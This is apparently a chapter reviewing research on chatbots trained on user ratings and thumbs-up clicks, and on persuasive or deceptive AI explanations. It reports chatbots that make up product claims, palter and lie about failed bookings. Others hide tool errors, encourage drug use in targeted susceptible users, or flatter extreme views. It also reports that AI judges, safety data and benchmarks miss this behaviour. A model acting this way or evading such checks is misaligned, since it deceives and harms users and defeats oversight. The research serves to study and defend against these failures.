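### A test with 200 people

The simulated shopper might differ from real shoppers, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of ten shopping problems. For each problem, ten people used a Llama 3 chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with partial hindsight.

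Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Over two rounds, they could ask a chatbot about the feature or the price, and it gave replies prepared in advance. They then bought a product or declined, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and a return counted as regret.

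| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew how their purchases had turned out, they were about equally satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and the hindsight-trained chatbot. A developer who tracked only these ratings would have had almost no reason to prefer either one, although users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Once people learned the outcome, that chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the hindsight-trained chatbot's rating hardly changed. Users who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher initial ratings also tended to make better purchases, but initial ratings of the other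 chatbot had no significant relation to purchase quality.

The chatbots' truthfulness probably explains much of this difference. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings made up information in eight of the ten problems, and the other did so in none. In this setting, accurate statements about the products led people to better choices. But the researchers had told participants exactly what to want, so one true fact was often enough to settle the decision. An explanation would have to offer more than that to help someone choose between two charities or two treatments.

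The differences in utility, later satisfaction and regret were all statistically significant. The study had many participants, but it used only ten problems with prepared replies, so it sampled little of each chatbot's behaviour. It shows that the choice of ratings matters for real people. Because no group used the chatbot as it was before training, the evidence that training on immediate ratings made the advice worse than before comes only from the simulated shoppers. The participants also spent no money of their own, which may have made them quicker to buy and return items.

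Liang and colleagues also compared the AI shopper directly with people. In ten further problems, 30 people each compared two stores, and the AI shopper preferred the same store as the majority every time. Its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. These results are encouraging, but ten problems is a small sample. An AI shopper that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time. Comparing the AI shopper with the majority also doesn't show how much individuals differ, and the AI shopper may be least like people in the unusual conversations that training leads to.

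### Indifference to the truth

A chatbot that gives false advice may have lost track of the facts, or may have them and not report them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Machine Bullshit* with the chatbots from the shop. They take the term "bullshit" from philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech produced without regard for its truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to say the opposite.

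Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. For each statement, p is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when the researchers separately ask it whether the statement is true, and y is 1 if the model told the user that it was true and 0 if it told the user that it was false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose that a chatbot is 90% confident that products A and B have a feature and 10% confident that C and D do. If it says yes for A and B and no for the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it says yes for A and C, its claims have nothing to do with its beliefs, and the index is 1. If it says yes only for C and D, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because systematic lying also depends on the truth. A low index is therefore no proof of honesty.

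Training on immediate ratings raised the index by 0.285. If the chatbot in the example says that A, B and C have the feature and D does not, its index is 0.42, even though three of its four claims match its beliefs. A rise in the index can therefore reflect either a consistent lean towards the pleasing answer or complete indifference. The correlation is undefined for a chatbot that always says yes.

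Counting false claims makes the results clearer. The researchers took the cheapest of the three products in each of 1,200 problems and varied what the chatbot's table showed about the feature the shopper wanted. The table below shows how often Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature.

| Chatbot's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
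| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, 73% of the chatbot's positive claims before training were about products listed as having the feature. After training, 39% were, slightly more than the 33% a shopper would get by choosing products at random. Llama 2 changed similarly.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased false claims more when information about a feature was missing than when it showed that the product lacked the feature. This conclusion depends on how the increase is measured. The increase was larger with missing information in percentage points (64 against 56) and in the odds ratios they tested, but smaller as a multiple of the original rate (about fourfold against almost sixfold).

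They also found that the chatbots had mostly stopped reporting the facts rather than become confused about them. Much as in the diamond vault example, the information was still in the model but did not reach the user. This evidence is limited because they measured belief by the probability of a one-word answer, which, as they acknowledge, may capture a model's uncertainty poorly. Also, when the table lists a feature, the question tests little more than whether the model can read the table.

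### Misleading without false statements

*Machine Bullshit* also sorts misleading language into four categories. The researchers had an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, label the chatbots' replies. They then estimated how much higher or lower the shopper's utility was when a reply fell into each category, holding the other three constant.

| Category | Meaning | Increase in the shop after training | Associated change in utility, before → after training |
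|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 39.8% | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | −0.15 → 0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead through what they omit | 57.8% | −0.49 → −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 → −0.53 |

Paltering grew the most, and after training it was associated with the largest loss. In one example, a shopper needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the chatbot correctly said that options A and C had one and that C was cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended option B, at $268, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", although its table did not specify B's filter. Little in this reply was false, but it called C "a great option" that was a bit more expensive, without mentioning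 that C had the filter.

The loss of 0.89 probably overstates the harm from paltering itself, because the estimate controls for the other kinds of misleading language but not for the difficulty of the shopping problem. The incentive to palter is strongest when the cheapest product is unsuitable, and shoppers are more likely to choose badly in those cases whatever the chatbot says.

The categories are also hard to apply. When the researchers asked 1,200 people to look for them in replies to 30 questions, agreement between individuals was only slightly better than chance, and almost nonexistent for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning first and about nine in ten of their verdicts matched the judge's, though the researchers concede that the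 reasoning probably swayed them. If people can't agree on whether a reply is misleading, they are unlikely to penalise it reliably in their ratings, so paltering may persist even when they try to reward honesty.

The same chatbots misled less outside the shopping experiment. On a new set of 2,400 questions to 100 kinds of AI assistant, each category of misleading answer increased by 8% to 10% after training. On political questions, the increases were 4% to 10%. Some assistants in the new set were instructed to sell something, such as a used car with a misfiring engine.

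Instructions can also make models use misleading language without further training. When the researchers told commercial models to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, all four categories of misleading language became more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to reason before answering did not reliably help. It increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by 21% and 12% respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Shops that deploy chatbots still have a reason to instruct them to sell, but these figures may not hold for current models because the ones tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

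## Experiments on training with users' thumbs-up

The simulated shoppers compared two stores' chatbots, but people who use a commercial chatbot seldom compare answers. They may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, and companies can collect these clicks for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated clicks. The chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded them for it and to behave normally with everyone else.

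### Training on single labels

When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, only the answers differ. A thumbs-up also depends on who gave it and what they asked. Someone who has just had bad news may dislike any answer, and someone enjoying a chat may like any. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to pairs of answers, so it cannot be applied directly to these clicks. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which does not require pairs. It makes answers with a positive label more likely and answers with a negative label less likely.

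They trained Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, in a loop:

1. The chatbot talks to a large number of simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a different opening situation for each conversation.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
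4. KTO trains the chatbot on these labels, and the loop starts again with the updated chatbot.

In each round, the chatbot learned from 100 conversations with a thumbs-up and 100 with a thumbs-down, out of 1,600. The labels were relative, so in the first round, when nearly every reply was harmless, the thumbs-up went to replies that users liked slightly more than the rest. The researchers repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

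### Four kinds of conversation

In the first experiments, all the simulated users could be won over by harmful means.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish | Almost always appropriate | Encouraged the wish and left out the dangers |
| Booking assistant | No mention that the booking had failed | Almost always appropriate | Lied about the booking or steered the user away from it |
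| Advice on a harmful first step | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Some bad advice | Played down the risks, so users took the step far more often |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Often agreed | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The therapy setting covered 12 topics, from overspending to violence. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was nervous about a food critic's visit and considered taking heroin again. The trained chatbot told him that a small dose was "a great idea".

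The booking chatbot used a software tool that always failed, and only the chatbot could see the error message. It told a couple who wanted a table for their anniversary that it had "successfully booked" one. In other conversations it carried on as if nothing had failed, or questioned whether the user should travel at all. The chatbot had the same incentive as the agent that hid its CUDA errors.

In the third setting, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained chatbot answered that one dose would hardly matter. The patient skipped it and reported feeling "free and liberated", and the chatbot congratulated them. As in the hindsight experiments with shoppers, the user's experience after the decision influenced the later ratings, but organ rejection might appear only after those ratings. A rating given after the first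 pleasant day but before the harm can reward bad advice even more than an immediate rating would.

Problematic behaviour increased sharply within a few rounds of training. In a later version of the therapy experiment, the share of replies to susceptible users that GPT-4o-mini rated harmful reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

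### Targeting susceptible users

Many people would give a therapy chatbot a bad rating for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Susceptible users, whom they call "gameable", gave the chatbot good ratings when it supported their harmful wishes, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, supposedly from earlier conversations, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

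Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice almost exclusively to them. One example used two versions of a man called Mateo, who had shouted at his assistant chef and snapped at his wife. The chatbot praised the "independent" Mateo for his honesty and offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. It told the "gullible" Mateo, who sent the same message, that his staff were weak and that his wife should be "more submissive".

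In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both groups, the chatbot learned even faster when the notes did not mention gullibility and differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. Without notes, when the two groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot used the user's next message to tell them apart. It made many mistakes, and 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with the others.

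How sure the chatbot must be that a user is susceptible depends on how a harmful reply changes ratings. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. The harmful reply has the higher expected rating only if the user is more than two-thirds likely to be susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, a cue that is more than twice as common among them is enough. If only 2% are, the cue must be more than 98 times as common. The follow-up experiments used equal groups, so they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could find a 2% minority from faint cues, and the notes in the main experiment were strong cues.

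Their blog post of the same title argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share, since a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. If 2% of users are susceptible, a company with a million labelled conversations would have 20,000 from them. That should be plenty to learn from, provided the chatbot can tell these users from the rest.

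Paid raters are harder to manipulate than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that remembers its users can learn different tricks for different people.

### Why average scores hide the harm

Suppose that 10,000 people use a chatbot that always gives harmful advice to the 200 who are susceptible and always gives good advice to the other 9,800. The average rate of harm is 2%, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of finding no harmful advice. Yet a susceptible user who asks 20 questions gets 20 harmful answers. If the chatbot instead gave harmful advice at random in 2% of its replies, the average would be the same, but a user who asked 20 questions would probably get no harmful answers.

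Standard tests can miss even more than a random sample would, because their questions don't include notes describing a gullible user. Williams and colleagues ran three such tests, all of which give worse models higher scores. The first measures how much a user's opinion sways the model's answers to quiz questions, and the second measures the same effect on its feedback on a piece of work. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

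| Chatbot | Swayed on quiz answers | Swayed in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistant | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original model, and the booking assistant that had learned to lie scored exactly the same. A reader of the blog post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included the notes about a susceptible user. The researchers expected the scores would then be much worse. They thought a company could afford to run such tests on every user's notes but would probably still miss some of the harm.

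### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe and unsafe answers into every round of training. The examples came from two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They reduced harm slightly in some settings but did not help much even when they made up 75% of the training data.

The therapy chatbot trained with safety data had the best test scores in the table, well below the original model's (lower is better), but it still encouraged harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on the tests would wrongly conclude that the safety data had solved the problem. The chatbot plausibly learned to behave well on the tests but not with dependent users because the safety data resembles the test questions more than it resembles conversations with those users.

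### Filtering with an AI judge

As a second remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and none solved the problem.

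For therapy and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned the behaviour from those that remained. Suppose replies to a gambler range from 0 (firm advice to stop) to 10 (encouragement to bet the rent money), and the judge removes everything above 3. Users still rate a 3 above a 2 and a 2 above a 1. Training on these ratings makes more encouraging replies more likely in general, and soon the chatbot produces 6s and 7s. The judge removes those too, but that does not reverse what the chatbot has already learned. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected almost 100% of conversations.

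According to the blog post, this appears to be what happened. If so, removing every harmful example from a dataset is not enough. Developers would also have to make sure that users do not consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, which is much harder to check.

For bookings and advice, the judge often failed to recognise the harm. Filtering stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. One man who wanted a film festival pass had mentioned that subtitles might tire him. When the booking failed with an error, the assistant agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning the error. The judge let such replies through, although it could see the error message and had been told that hiding errors from users is deception. The advice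 about subtitles is reasonable, and users are less likely to discover this kind of deception than a false claim that a booking was made.

The judge was more useful for checking finished replies. In the therapy and political settings, it could have blocked most of the harmful ones. That would protect users from blatant harm, but the chatbot would still tend to produce harmful replies.

### The reasons the chatbot wrote down

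Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, in a "scratchpad" hidden from the user. They instructed it to keep asking why it had chosen its goal. The chatbot had not written out such reasoning during training, so it had never been directly rewarded for writing one justification instead of another.

The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, it had notes that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. It recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, and in one of them it wrote "The doctors are wrong, and I am right". In rare cases it wrote openly about exploiting the user. When asked to reason in the same way, the booking assistant wrote that mentioning the error was "not helpful".

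The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these texts cannot prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. The texts are better evidence about the chatbot's explanations, which justified the advice as good for the user. That justification was false, but it would probably have reassured anyone who read it. Writing out its reasoning almost never led the chatbot to change its advice.

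### Are the simulated users realistic?

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed their simulated users to be exploitable. They told the rating model that a susceptible user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", so that user's ratings were bound to reward encouragement. Some events were also unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues concede, because the booking tool always failed and the harmful first step was always enjoyable.

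The researchers reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give ratings like these. They expect that some would, because real users have the usual weaknesses of raters, such as liking agreement, and a few may reward harmful answers on purpose. The researchers wanted to show that manipulation can develop in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically.

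The reply is convincing for the booking assistant, whose users don't have to be gullible, because nobody can penalise an error they cannot see. The reply is less convincing for the targeting result, which requires susceptible people to click often enough, to reward the same kind of answer, and to be recognisable. The simulated minority met all these conditions because one language model played every member from similar instructions. Real users are less uniform, and commercial developers seldom train on clicks alone.

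A later study, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), also used KTO and suggests that a larger group of biased users can affect a model's behaviour in general. The honesty score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell substantially when nearly 40% of the feedback came from biased users. The score combines several kinds of dishonesty, including sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. Like the averages above, it could easily miss harm limited to 2% of users.

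### Meta's experiment with real users

Meta has trained models on the reactions of real users, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks for the GPT-4o update it withdrew. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. The researchers chose this reaction partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

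They trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of which had received a heart, to predict the probability that a reply would get one. At first it worked very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts users gave.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

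| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase of 28% is far too large to be due to chance. The increase of 9.7% is less certain, and its margin of error runs from under 1% to almost 19%. That margin may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person can send many.

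The chatbot got some of its hearts by saying goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye after every message, for example to a user who was typing gibberish. A heart in the original data was partly a sign that the conversation had gone well, but ending a conversation early does not make it go well.

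Other effects were harder to notice. The reward model gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down, and filtering its training data hardly helped. It was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Safety scores fell in both versions trained to earn hearts, even though safety had its own reward. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, which is generous given that helpfulness fell by 16%.

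It is unclear whether users were worse off. The helpfulness score predicts what paid raters would prefer, so it does not measure how users fared. Most of the visible change was in tone, with more cheerful language and more exclamation marks, and some users may have enjoyed the chatbot more.

The experiment neither confirms nor rules out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependent users are most likely to be found. But Han and colleagues report averages for each type of conversation, not for susceptible users, and they did not track what people did after the chat. Users gave one heart per 1,000 replies, so if the chatbot treated a small minority of them differently, the totals would barely change.

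Han and colleagues suggest that future training should reward hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. This would probably stop the repeated goodbyes, because saying goodbye to someone who has just asked a question is plainly unhelpful. It would do less to prevent the advice about subtitles, because a rater who couldn't see the failed booking might well consider it helpful.

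## Experiments on explanations and the decisions people make

The booking assistant's remark that subtitles can be tiring was true, easy to follow and well suited to discouraging the simulated user, but it didn't help him decide, because he didn't know that the booking had failed. Other researchers have given explanations to real people and recorded what they then believed or chose. These experiments measure four different properties of an explanation.

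| Property | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The reasons are true and support the answer | Checks of facts and logic |
| Clear | The reader can follow it | Ratings of fluency, reading level |
| Convincing | The reader moves towards the answer | Change in belief, share of people who follow the AI |
| Useful for deciding | The reader chooses better than they would without it | Decisions compared with an answer key or an expert panel |

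An accurate explanation gives reasons that are true and that support the answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a true reason that doesn't support the answer. One sentence describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. A second mentions only two boys throwing pebbles into water, so it plainly follows from the first. The researchers told GPT-4 to defend the answer "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor conflicts with it. Its explanation was that the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path. That is true, but a sentence can leave out details and still follow from another.

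### Wrong answers that look right

Ajwani and colleagues took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and, for each, picked a wrong option that they considered only slightly worse than the right one. They instructed three models to convince an audience that this option was "definitely correct". Online workers rated how convincing the option was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading a model's explanation, and also rated the explanation itself.

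| Author of the explanation | Convincing, before → after | Fluency | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 → 3.53 | 4.85 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 → 3.72 | 4.55 | 3.86 |
| ChatGPT | 3.74 → 3.84 | 4.46 | 4.04 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The workers found few factual errors in GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers. An AI judge that looked for persuasion strategies found that over 60% of the explanations for these questions used facts or evidence selectively. GPT-4 seems to have argued for wrong answers largely by choosing true but misleading statements, as the shop chatbots learned to do.

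The figures are less reliable than they look. The workers rated the same wrong options in all three cases, so their scores before reading any explanation should have been about equal. Those scores differ by up to 0.78, which is more than any explanation added, so the table cannot show which model is the most persuasive. Some of the wrong options are also defensible. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of. The marked answer is "control", but ChatGPT argued for "trouble", which is reasonable enough that a reader who comes to find it plausible has hardly been deceived.

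The experiment also had no explanations of right answers for comparison, so it leaves open whether an honest explanation would have raised people's opinion of the right answer by more. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so the sophistry was intentional. The experiment does show that fluent, mostly factual text can raise people's opinion of a wrong answer.

### Honest and deceptive explanations of headlines

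Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared honest and deceptive AI explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They had GPT-3 complete "This is true because" and "This is false because" for true and false news headlines. After checking the facts and logic themselves, they kept 28 headlines, each with one honest explanation and one deceptive explanation that argued for the wrong verdict. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, reading level or tone.

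The study had 589 American participants, who judged either headlines or trivia. Each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. The AI gave everyone both honest and deceptive feedback.

| Deceptive feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
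|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Both additional effects were statistically significant, but the wrong verdict alone, with no reasons given, still accounts for about 70% of the total damage in each column.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 points more on false ones. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and the difference could arise simply because people who start out roughly right have more room to get worse than to improve, rather than because the deceptive arguments were better. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison with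 a bare verdict is better evidence because both kinds of feedback move ratings in the same direction.

For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the reasons in a deceptive explanation did not support its verdict than when they did. This difference is about as much as the explanations had added to belief on average. Some readers apparently noticed that the argument did not work. For true headlines, the researchers found no significant difference between valid and invalid arguments. It may be easier to make people doubt something than believe it, so that even a poor argument is enough to create doubt.

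A valid argument from false premises remained effective, and checking its logic would not reveal that the premises are false. Danry and colleagues describe a chatbot that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and cites two processes, lyophilization and chromatography. Manufacturers use both, but nothing suggests that either causes significant emissions. A reader needs to know something about emissions to reject this claim.

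People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less susceptible to deceptive feedback. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. This fits the suspicion that feeling knowledgeable does not protect people as knowledge would, though the study did not test what participants knew.

More encouragingly, accurate AI verdicts in the same experiment increased belief in true headlines and reduced belief in false ones, with or without explanations. So whether the AI helps or harms a reader who can't check its explanation depends on how often it is right.

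### Persuasive conversations and the accuracy of their claims

The headlines in that study were either true or false, and the researchers decided which explanations would be deceptive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how developers' attempts to make a model more persuasive affect its accuracy. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in opinion, in percentage points, between people who had such a conversation and people who did not.

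They also counted 466,769 checkable claims and had a language model with web search score each one for accuracy. Its scores correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84. 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

The most effective instruction told the models to present plenty of facts and evidence. It produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Telling the models to appeal to the user's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Across the eight instructions tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

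Instructing models to give facts made some of them less accurate. With the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The information instruction also lowered the share of GPT-4.5's claims that were accurate, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

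Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is close to Christiano's worry about a search for the most compelling explanation, except that the reward was a change of opinion rather than a rating.

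| Comparison | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Llama models, most persuasive reply selected | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open Llama models, trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against that of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models, ten times as much computing power in training | +1.8 | Higher |

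Selecting for persuasion thus reduced accuracy only slightly, although the models chose from just a dozen replies and a stronger search might reduce it more. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is much larger, but outsiders cannot see what changed in its training. The last row is an exception to the general pattern. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The results therefore do not show that a persuasive model has to be inaccurate.

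Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that false claims are a side effect of making many claims quickly, rather than what persuades people. Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive when the total number of claims was held constant. Telling the largest Llama model to fabricate information did not significantly increase persuasion either, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

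The researchers estimated what would happen if a developer combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Each conversation would contain about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, which is between six and seven false claims. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, which is about one false claim.

The effects can also last, with 36% to 42% of the initial shift remaining a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. But the study can't show whether people were worse off, since political opinions have no answer key and some people may have ended up with views they would endorse on reflection. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models (2026)* tested the persuasiveness of newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the ranking of models was similar across issues.

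### Following the AI more without deciding better

A decision with a known outcome allows a stricter test. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people decide whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about the person, such as study time or education, and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Depending on the group, the prediction appeared alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

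Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). But people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive text did not further increase how often they followed it, perhaps because participants found the text exaggerated.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. This is over-reliance, because the other option was correct in those cases. The share of participants who were more accurate than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with a neutral explanation, and 23% to 24% with the persuasive ones, but these differences were not significant.

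To see how people can follow an AI more without deciding better, let q be the share of the AI's predictions that are right. A person follows a share r of the right predictions and a share w of the wrong ones. With two options, rejecting a wrong prediction means choosing correctly, so

share of correct decisions = q · r + (1 − q) · (1 − w).

An explanation improves decisions if it raises q · r by more than it raises (1 − q) · w. The table gives invented figures for an AI that is right 70% of the time.

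| | Follows right predictions (r) | Follows wrong predictions (w) | Follows the AI overall | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 90% | 70% | 84% | 72% |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 93% | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Explanation that makes no difference | 93% | 77% | 88% | 72% |
| Explanation that hides mistakes | 91% | 85% | 89% | 68% |

A developer who measured only how often people followed the AI would choose the explanation in the last row, which is the most harmful, and reject the only useful one.

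The result from Marusich and colleagues doesn't rule out a small benefit. By the formula, if an explanation raised both r and w by five points, accuracy would rise by two points because the AI is usually right, even though people would be no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. An effect of that size could easily have gone undetected with 80 people per type of explanation. If the AI were wrong more often than right, the same increase in r and w would lower accuracy.

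GPT-4o wrote the explanations in this experiment from the same facts that participants could see in the table, so the explanations could highlight a relevant fact but not add a new one. Participants also learned the outcome of every decision, which gave them a chance to notice how often the AI failed. Chatbot users rarely get that feedback, so they may over-rely on AI more than the participants did.

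### Choosing which innovations to reject

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how explanations affect decisions in real work. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 health innovations submitted to an MIT Solve competition. They worked without AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with AI recommendations and a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners, although news coverage has described all of them as experienced.

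Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who had AI assistance were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They were more inclined to agree when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. But the rationales did not improve the quality of decisions more than recommendations alone did.

Accounts of the study differ on whether AI that gave rationales was better than no AI. The 2025 version reports that evaluators did better with AI than without it, whether or not it gave rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". In both versions, adding the rationale brought no improvement over the recommendation alone.

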